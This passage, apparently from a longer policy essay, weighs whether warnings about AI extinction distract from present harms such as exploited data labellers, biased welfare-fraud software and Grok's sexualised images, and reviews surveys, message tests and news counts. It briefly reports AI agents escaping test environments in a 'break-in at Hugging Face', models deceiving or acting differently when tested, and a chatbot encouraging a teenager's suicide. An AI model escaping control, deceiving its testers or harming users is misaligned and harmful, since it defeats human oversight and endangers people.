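Many people who want strong action on AI argue for it without relying on a probability of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's statement calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without saying how large the risk is. An expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future thinks extinction could be more likely than not, but also argues, without relying on that estimate, that every other effort to make society resilient is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI until developers can make them safely, while people keep the safe applications they already have.

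The obvious objection is that if high stakes alone justify action, governments should prepare for any disaster anyone can imagine, including an alien invasion. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It could justify stopping AI development to prevent a catastrophe, or building a superintelligence as quickly as possible in case of a plague that only it could cure.

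Most real versions of the precautionary principle are more modest. The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at the summit where the climate convention was opened for signature, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The threat must therefore be credible, and the benefits of the remedy must justify the expense.

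AI is a credible threat in a way that aliens aren't. Companies are openly trying to build the kind of AI that would be dangerous, many of the people who understand it best are worried, and weaker systems have already got out of their test environments. This falls well short of the evidence for global warming, but the threat isn't purely imaginary. People who want deep emissions cuts because nobody can rule out social collapse at 3°C are already acting on an unquantified danger, so they should be slow to dismiss AI merely because its danger is unquantified.

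Some policies for reducing AI risk require people to give up more than others. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people highly value AI's likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers reducing nuclear arsenals, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance, and researching AI safety, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI never caused a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could justify restricting openly released models to the people who would lose out, if its only reason was a risk estimate that nobody can explain.

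Inspecting how AI companies run their tests would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and the break-in at Hugging Face is enough to justify it. A worldwide halt could do a great deal of harm, and people might die because a medicine arrived ten years late. Supporters of a halt need better evidence than a survey in which the median answer doubles when the question is narrowed.

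## Must attention to extinction come at the expense of present harms?

A government inspector who spends a month checking whether one AI model could escape its makers can't spend that month checking whether another wrongly denies people benefits. Critics of extinction warnings think such choices come up all the time, and that the people AI harms today usually lose. Those who fear extinction tend to reply that a society can worry about both problems at once.

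### The critics' case

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later the paper's four writers, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They accused the letter's backers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading old prejudices, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

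Gebru and her colleagues also disliked the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of an AI system as a mind will blame the system when it does harm, rather than the company that built it. They wanted different people to make the decisions, including migrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, since they thought most academics enjoying the AI boom depended on Silicon Valley for money.

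Much of this is compatible with the letter. Both groups wanted ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and neither trusted unelected technology leaders to decide. Gebru and her colleagues also denied that the race to build ever larger models was inevitable, as anyone who calls for a pause must. But they thought the letter's backers had the wrong reasons and priorities. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

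Three months later the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that it encourages countries to race one another, which suits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell), who told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". In 2026 Jack Stilgoe said, according to *Prospect*, that people who write rules for a fantasy "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

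Other critics make a milder claim. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but recommends dealing with more urgent harms first, especially now that researchers have less money. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus, an objection few people who fear extinction would dispute.

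### Harms that need no superintelligence

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had used the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled passages describing child abuse, torture and suicide. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and one described the work as torture. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a doctor in Nairobi had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Kenya. The ChatGPT case is especially awkward because the work was meant to make AI safer. Someone who tested only the finished chatbot would have judged the filter a success and missed the harm to the workers.

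Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to help decide which requests for advances on universal credit, the country's main working-age benefit, to investigate for fraud. The department's own analysis in February 2024 found that the system wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The department responded that a human always makes the final decision. It had not yet checked for bias by race or sex.

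In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users had found that they could post someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person. The group extrapolated these totals from a sample, but the harm would be serious even if the true figures were a tenth as large.

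Some well-known examples are less well supported. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a 2026 article, repeats the claim that an AI system rated credit card applicants differently by gender. The most famous such complaint was about Apple's card, but New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

In the three better cases, people know who was responsible and roughly what would have helped, which is much of what Gebru and her colleagues argued. But talk of extinction is hard to blame for any of them. OpenAI signed its contracts with Sama in 2021, before ChatGPT and the pause letter. The British department had its own reasons for not publishing an embarrassing document. If extinction warnings did damage here, they did so by slowing the remedy, which is much harder to demonstrate than the harm.

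### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, a team made up mostly of philosophers, found that critics had made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces but had hardly ever set it out in an academic paper. So they did it for them. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy and push for self-regulation.
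3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislation on AI that may exist in the future.

They then add the premise that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

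Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do, because the product excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. ChatGPT surely does explain most of the growth. But they also say there is no evidence that the warnings raised investment at all, and a critic could fairly reply that nobody has searched thoroughly for such evidence.

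On the influence of executives, they point out that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products, usually by downplaying the dangers. This shows that executives don't need talk of extinction to influence debate, though such talk could still help them.

Their weakest evidence concerns how companies frame the discussion. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. But Google was apologising for an embarrassment already in the news, so its response doesn't show what it would choose to discuss. And a company can make it difficult for staff to report faults in a current model while still speaking freely about a distant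 superintelligence.

Legislation offers better evidence that attention to extinction need not come at the expense of present harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Politicians clearly had not forgotten present harms, though a list of signed bills doesn't show how much time they spent on each subject. California's legislators, for example, spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

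Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", though they don't say it is false. They accept that some distraction may occur and mainly doubt that it is significant. The paper's second author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues attacked. The paper lists his affiliation on its first page, and it doesn't weaken the arguments, but readers should know about it.

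### What the reconstruction leaves out

Swoboda and colleagues say that they are not attributing the argument to anyone in particular. This lets them test a clean version of it, but it also means that they can refute that version without answering Gebru and her colleagues. The complaint that talk of digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines would be just as strong if nobody had ever diverted time or money from present harms to extinction.

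Critics also object to who gets heard. Swoboda and colleagues reply to the point about executives by noting that academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society groups also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But Gebru and her colleagues had already objected to letting academics speak for everyone else, so pointing to more academics doesn't answer them. In 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Bender made a similar point about "how expertise is being constructed". The essayist who quotes her in Prospect adds that people in the AI industry, whether boosters or doomers, get "wide-eyed credulity", while critics are ignored or put in the "sceptics box".

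The essayist is right about the coverage. No data labeller in Nairobi has had an audience like Coxon's. But being ignored doesn't make someone an authority on everything. A welfare lawyer knows far more than Geoffrey Hinton about how a benefits appeal goes wrong, and a former labeller knows more about what labelling does to people, but neither has any special insight into whether a training method will produce a system that deceives its testers. How much public money should go to each problem depends on what people value as well as on what engineers know, and engineers have no more right to settle it than anyone else.

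If AI really had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, it would matter very little who had framed the discussion. So Prospect is wrong to say that the real counter-argument to people like Coxon concerns the framing of the debate and has nothing to do with probabilities.

### When is attention a distraction?

People call something a distraction when it gets more attention than it deserves. If a paramedic leaves a patient with a broken wrist to treat one with a heart attack, nobody would say that the heart attack distracted her. To show that extinction warnings distract from present harms, a critic therefore has to show both that the warnings take attention away from those harms and that the danger of extinction doesn't warrant that attention.

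*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI, argues that doubts about how likely a distant threat is make it relatively more attractive to work on other problems. These include poverty, global health and climate change as well as present harms from AI. A donor who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible may well see malaria nets as the alternative to AI safety research, and may never have considered funding a campaign for data workers.

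Most critics think the danger is remote. Melanie Mitchell called it "very unlikely and speculative". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) sorts AI risks by how much evidence supports them and how tractable they are, putting lost jobs and concentrated power on Level 1 and misaligned superintelligence on Level 2. This is a reasonable summary of what people know, but a list of priorities should also consider how bad each outcome would be.

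The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, attacks the *Nature* editorial for the same omission. He is not neutral either, since he founded the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk with Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

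Price suggests holding AI to the safety standard of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, which he treats as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. *Nature*'s editors had nowhere near enough evidence to say that the risk from AI was below that limit, and he calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

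Price is right about the editorial's headline. If nobody can rule out a disaster on this scale, "stop talking" is bad advice. But his rule settles only whether to take a danger seriously, which is a very low bar. Among 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a government could take that seriously by paying a few good people to study it. One objection is that high stakes alone could then justify stopping anything. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, and that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. That answer depends on who counts as an expert, which is the question Bender raises.

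*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued, in reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. At the time there was a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had "very likely already begun". The article argued that if the executives who signed the statement really believed that existing AI or its immediate successors could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

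This was a good challenge in 2023, and it still is for anyone who signs such a statement and goes back to work. But a danger can need attention years before it arrives. Coxon and Evan Hubinger agree that the models of 2026 can't cause extinction, but they worry about models that may exist within ten years, and many useful precautions would take about that long. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments on both sides of the AI debate, includes the view that if the risk is centuries away, future people will be better placed to deal with it. That is sensible for a risk so distant, but this one may be only ten or twenty years away, and most of the people who will have to deal with it are already working.

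### Is there only so much to go round?

The distraction argument also assumes that attention, money and regulation come in fixed amounts, so that devoting more of them to extinction leaves less for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reject this assumption, as do most people who fear extinction. The assumption is true only in some settings.

Attention is close to fixed for one reader on one morning, or for the front page of one newspaper, but it is more flexible over a year. An alarming story about extinction may take space from a story about biased welfare software, but it may also take space from football, and some readers drawn in by extinction will go on to read about the welfare software. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for such a distraction in survey experiments on 10,800 people and found none.

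Whether funding work on extinction takes money from work on present harms depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Effective altruists who fund AI safety would probably have given much of it to other extreme risks or to global health, not to Gebru's institute. But if a foundation with a fixed budget for "AI and society" hires an expert on runaway AI, it has one less salary for an expert on discrimination.

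Researchers can't easily switch between work on extinction risk and work on present harms. A specialist in employment law can't quickly become an engineer who tests models for deception, so in the short run the two fields compete for researchers less than critics fear. In the long run they compete for talented students, because each student can start only one career. Price cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how Stanford and other elite universities became fixated on the "AI apocalypse", in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

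Regulators come closest to having a fixed amount of staff time to divide, at least until the next budget. A regulator with 100 staff-days, for example, can't finish two audits of the same AI company, one for discrimination and one for dangerous behaviour, if each takes 60 staff-days. Whichever audit it puts first comes at the expense of the other.

Now suppose that 25 days of the work are common to both audits, because both require the same access to the company's systems, the same training records and the same staff interviews. If the inspectors do this work only once, the two audits take 95 days, which leaves the regulator five to spare. Both audits would fit in the available time with any overlap of 20 days or more. Price likewise argues that scarce time and money are a reason for a joined-up approach, because specialists who work separately will duplicate effort.

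Even when audits share work, a third with the same overlap would add 35 days and exceed the budget again. If a minister, alarmed by a headline, orders the audit for dangerous behaviour to be twice as thorough, that audit would need more than the 100 days available, and the discrimination audit would get nothing. But if alarm persuades parliament to pay for 20 more staff-days, both audits can go ahead even with no overlap. Whether extinction warnings help or harm people who suffer from AI now therefore depends on how politicians respond to the warnings.

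### Attempts to join the agendas

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University proposed connecting what they called "two seemingly separate communities" of researchers, one working on immediate problems with fairly clear players and parameters, the other on less certain long-term concerns. Their main reason was path dependence, which means that today's choices limit later ones. If governments let companies deploy AI in welfare offices without keeping records or accepting outside checks, it will be much harder to impose these requirements later, when the systems are more powerful.

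In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the division between near-term and long-term camps is partly an illusion, because the two labels combine four different choices. Researchers choose whether to study today's AI or much more advanced AI, whether to study its immediate or distant effects, how certain a problem must be before they will work on it, and how extreme it must be. Each choice is a matter of degree, and many problems don't fit either camp.

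| Problem | AI it requires | When people feel the effects | How well people understand it | Plausible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased checks for benefit fraud | Today's | Now | Well | Hardship for many thousands |
| Mass surveillance that outlasts the government that set it up | Today's | Over decades | Partly | A lasting loss of freedom |
| A pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help | Today's or slightly better | Within years | Partly | Millions or billions of deaths |
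| Runaway superintelligence | Far beyond today's | Unknown | Poorly | Extinction |

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried most about problems like surveillance. People who study superintelligence tend to overlook surveillance because it needs no advance in technology, and people who study present harms may overlook it because its worst effects are decades away.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how thinking in camps makes people misread each other. Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng explicitly objected on those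 grounds when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and connects present harms to existential risk. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, which Bostrom and Toby Ord have in mind, a superintelligence or something similar causes an abrupt disaster on a huge scale. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions build up and interact until societies have lost much of their resilience, and then a shock that they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

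For example, fake videos could make people in a country distrust every official announcement, while automated fraud drains many households' savings and hackers using AI repeatedly shut down hospitals. None of this would end a civilisation. But if an epidemic then arrived, few people would believe the health ministry, the hospitals would already be failing, and the government could fall. If the same thing were happening in most other countries, nobody could help.

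On this view, Gebru's concerns and Hinton's could be early and late stages of one process. In 2023, however, Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's route to catastrophe resembles the one that Luke Kemp and his colleagues described for climate change, in which famine and extreme weather lead to war and the collapse of states. The argument is at least as plausible for the climate as it is for AI, and both kinds of disruption could easily strike the same fragile countries.

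Kasirzadeh has shown that the accumulative route is possible, but not that it is likely. Societies have survived wars, plagues and decades of propaganda, and she leaves it to others to find the critical thresholds. Her reconciliation is also somewhat uncomfortable, because wrongly accusing a disabled person of fraud is an injustice whether or not it helps to bring down civilisation. People who campaign against such injustices may not welcome having them treated as existential risks.

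Others have looked for remedies that address both present harms and extinction. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a *TIME* article by the AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. An essay in the magazine *Noema*, written from the sceptical side, similarly argued that a focus on present concerns would unite more people and also counter longer-term dangers, because a flawed and not very intelligent AI in a nuclear strike system is more likely to kill millions than a superintelligence is.

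If that is true, a critic can ask why anyone should pay for research on extinction as well. Swoboda and colleagues consider a version of this question, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only with the help of human failings such as recklessness, greed and bad regulation. There are plenty of other reasons to correct those failings, and doing so would deal with the threat too. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. A regulator who had thought only about discrimination would have little reason to ask whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

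### Where the agendas conflict

Laws have to specify which AI systems they cover, and people who fear different harms want them to cover different systems. Those who worry about extinction often favour a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the California bill that Newsom vetoed set the threshold at 10^26. Such a rule covers the most powerful models and leaves small companies alone, but it also misses almost every system that decides who gets a loan, a flat or a welfare payment. A model like the one Britain uses to look for benefit fraud probably needs less than a billionth of the compute in either threshold.

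One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill's supporters, by concentrating on the largest models, had overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. He was also worried about burdening California's AI companies. His point about small models is correct, but it justifies passing a second law rather than rejecting this one.

People who worry about present harms generally prefer to regulate by use, with strict duties for anyone who applies AI to hiring, policing or benefits. Such rules would have covered the British system but not the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing and no employer or welfare office was using them. A country that wants to prevent both kinds of harm needs both kinds of rule. These often apply to different organisations, so inspectors can share much less work than in the example of two audits of one company,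 and the regulator with 100 staff-days again needs close to 120.

The agendas can also call for different work on the same model. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a model's training data to remove bias and toxic language. Someone concerned with discrimination may see this as the most valuable thing a developer can do, while someone who fears that a model will learn to pursue its own goals may think it does nothing about that danger. A developer with limited staff and time cannot fully satisfy both.

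The two groups also disagree about secrecy. Gebru and her colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models so that outsiders can hold the companies to account. Someone who thinks the next model could help build a biological weapon will not want its design published, because anyone could then copy it. Companies could show the details to regulators in confidence, which might be enough for an inspector. But an artist still could not check for herself whether a company had trained its model on her paintings.

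## Have extinction warnings drawn attention away from present harms?

Critics and defenders of extinction warnings argued for some time about whether the warnings distract from present harms before anyone tested it. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so and found no consistent sign that people who read alarming headlines became less concerned about the harm AI already does. The evidence is much patchier for editors, funders and legislators, who decide which harms to investigate, fund work on or ban.

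### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

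Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

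The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate risks, compared with the group that read nothing, were as follows.

| What people rated about immediate risks | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
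| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four P values would probably fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

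Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those increases is statistically significant. The single decrease is what the distraction argument predicts, and it missed the significance threshold by 0.001. If the experiment that found it had been the only one on impact, the paper would have needed a more cautious title. The third experiment didn't repeat the decrease. Its unadjusted P value implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

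In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were comparing the end of humanity with misinformation. Perhaps they didn't take the existential statements literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference.

### What five headlines can't show

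The participants answered soon after reading, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines. They also took place in 2024, after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and extensive news coverage, so even the group that read nothing had probably come across the idea that AI might kill everyone. The experiments therefore measured the effect of further exposure. If the earlier warnings had already changed people's priorities, all four groups would have been affected before the experiments began.

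Ratings also let people avoid choosing. Someone can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but an editor with one free page has to leave something out. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to conclude only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

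*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It notes that they do not settle whether the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms. Such a gap could affect officials even if the public remained aware of those harms.

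AlgorithmWatch's complaint is also about institutions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance. Hoes and Gilardi's survey of newspaper readers, published five months earlier, could hardly refute a claim about governance.

When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that extinction warnings had affected neither individual opinion nor the coalitions that lobby governments in the way critics feared. He also thought that people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work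 together. Narayanan still rejects most estimates of extinction risk, so he had no obvious reason to favour this conclusion.

### What moves people to act

Making people choose between messages comes closer to the problem that editors and campaigners face. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

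Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it came last in every group is overstated.

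The method ranks messages against one another, so a message that came last may still have moved some people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One line, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, which means people pick a message as best and worst equally often. People were also only predicting what they would do. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

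The test is also a year old and predates the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. A message about AI escaping human control may sound less abstract now, though that isn't certain.

The message that extinction campaigners care about most seems to be the one least likely to get a stranger to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues, who worry about extinction themselves, suggest campaigning on jobs and children instead. They hope that public anger over cases such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. The approach also raises a problem of honesty, because a parent who joins a campaign to protect children may feel used on learning that its organisers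 mainly wanted to stop superintelligence.

The result is also a problem for critics of extinction warnings, because if the warnings barely move the public, they are unlikely to be distracting it from other harms. The six themes did not include biased software or exploited data workers, the harms that Timnit Gebru and her colleagues write about most, and inequality, the closest theme, did poorly. Campaigners against discrimination may be losing public attention to fears about jobs more than to fears about extinction.

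Critics could answer that extinction warnings may persuade ministers even if they don't persuade voters. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves argue that when voters don't care much about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. Their foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that the public ranks AI low among important problems. A few well-connected people who fear extinction could then have a large effect on policy without persuading the public.

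### What newspapers print

A count of news articles about AI's harms suggests that extinction has not crowded out everything else. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported some negative effect of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and election manipulation, and a third covered legal risks and threats to people's rights. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, compared with 7.2 per cent for existential risks.

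So extinction was a minor subject, even over a period that included the open letter and the statement of 2023. But it appeared almost four times as often as AI's damage to the environment (1.9 per cent). The gap was much wider in outlets with a right-wing bias, at 9.1 per cent for existential risks and 0.7 per cent for environmental ones. The argument that extinction gets too much coverage is stronger when it is compared with AI's pollution than with discrimination.

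These counts have several weaknesses. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the articles, and in a test on 1,060 items it put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages kept them from collecting about three-quarters of the articles they identified, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. The counts also give a paragraph on page 20 the same weight as a front-page story. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), their companion study of six countries, uses a different list of risks and also finds that social and economic harms get the most coverage, but it covers the same months and uses much the same methods, so it adds little independent support.

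The main problem is that Allaham and colleagues give one total for almost three years. Coverage of biased software could have halved in the summer of 2023 and recovered by 2024 without changing that total much. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) provide a rough baseline. They studied 208 articles in three leading American newspapers from the year before generative AI took off, and found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. But the two studies sampled different newspapers and counted different things, so comparing them can't show how much coverage changed.

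### Money and hearings

Early evidence on funding didn't fit the distraction argument either. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after that spring's warnings, an increase from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias also rose that year. These figures rule out a collapse in funding or interest, but ChatGPT had made AI topics more popular in general, and the increases might have been larger without the warnings.

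People who fear extinction have received some far larger gifts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute, and dates it to 2024. The money came from cryptocurrency that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021, and the press reported the gift's size in 2024. The gift therefore can't have been a response to the warnings of 2023. Buterin also gave some of the same cryptocurrency to a Covid relief fund in India, so there is no particular reason to think that research on discrimination would otherwise have received the money.

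The best example of extinction taking attention from other subjects is probably the AI summit that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with problems such as bias. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit if someone deals with those problems elsewhere.

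Not all British politicians followed Sunak. A House of Lords committee soon said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including cyber attacks and images of child sexual abuse. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view but objects that even a focus on immediate harms can miss what happens in poorer countries such as Kenya, where misinformation was already doing damage before chatbots were available.

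In the United States, optimism about AI, more than warnings of extinction, seems to have competed with present harms for legislators' attention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and tended to put AI's promised benefits ahead of its current harms. But two of the hearings were entirely about present problems, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes, and Margaret Mitchell, who had objected to the pause letter, testified at the last of the six.

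State governments show a similar pattern. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. They found that the reports consistently stressed benefits over risks and discussed the risks only briefly. The committees also tended to treat each risk in isolation, whereas academic researchers stress how technology and society combine to produce harm. If these committees neglected people whom AI harms today, it was probably because they were thinking about growth rather than extinction.

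### The laws of 2025 and 2026

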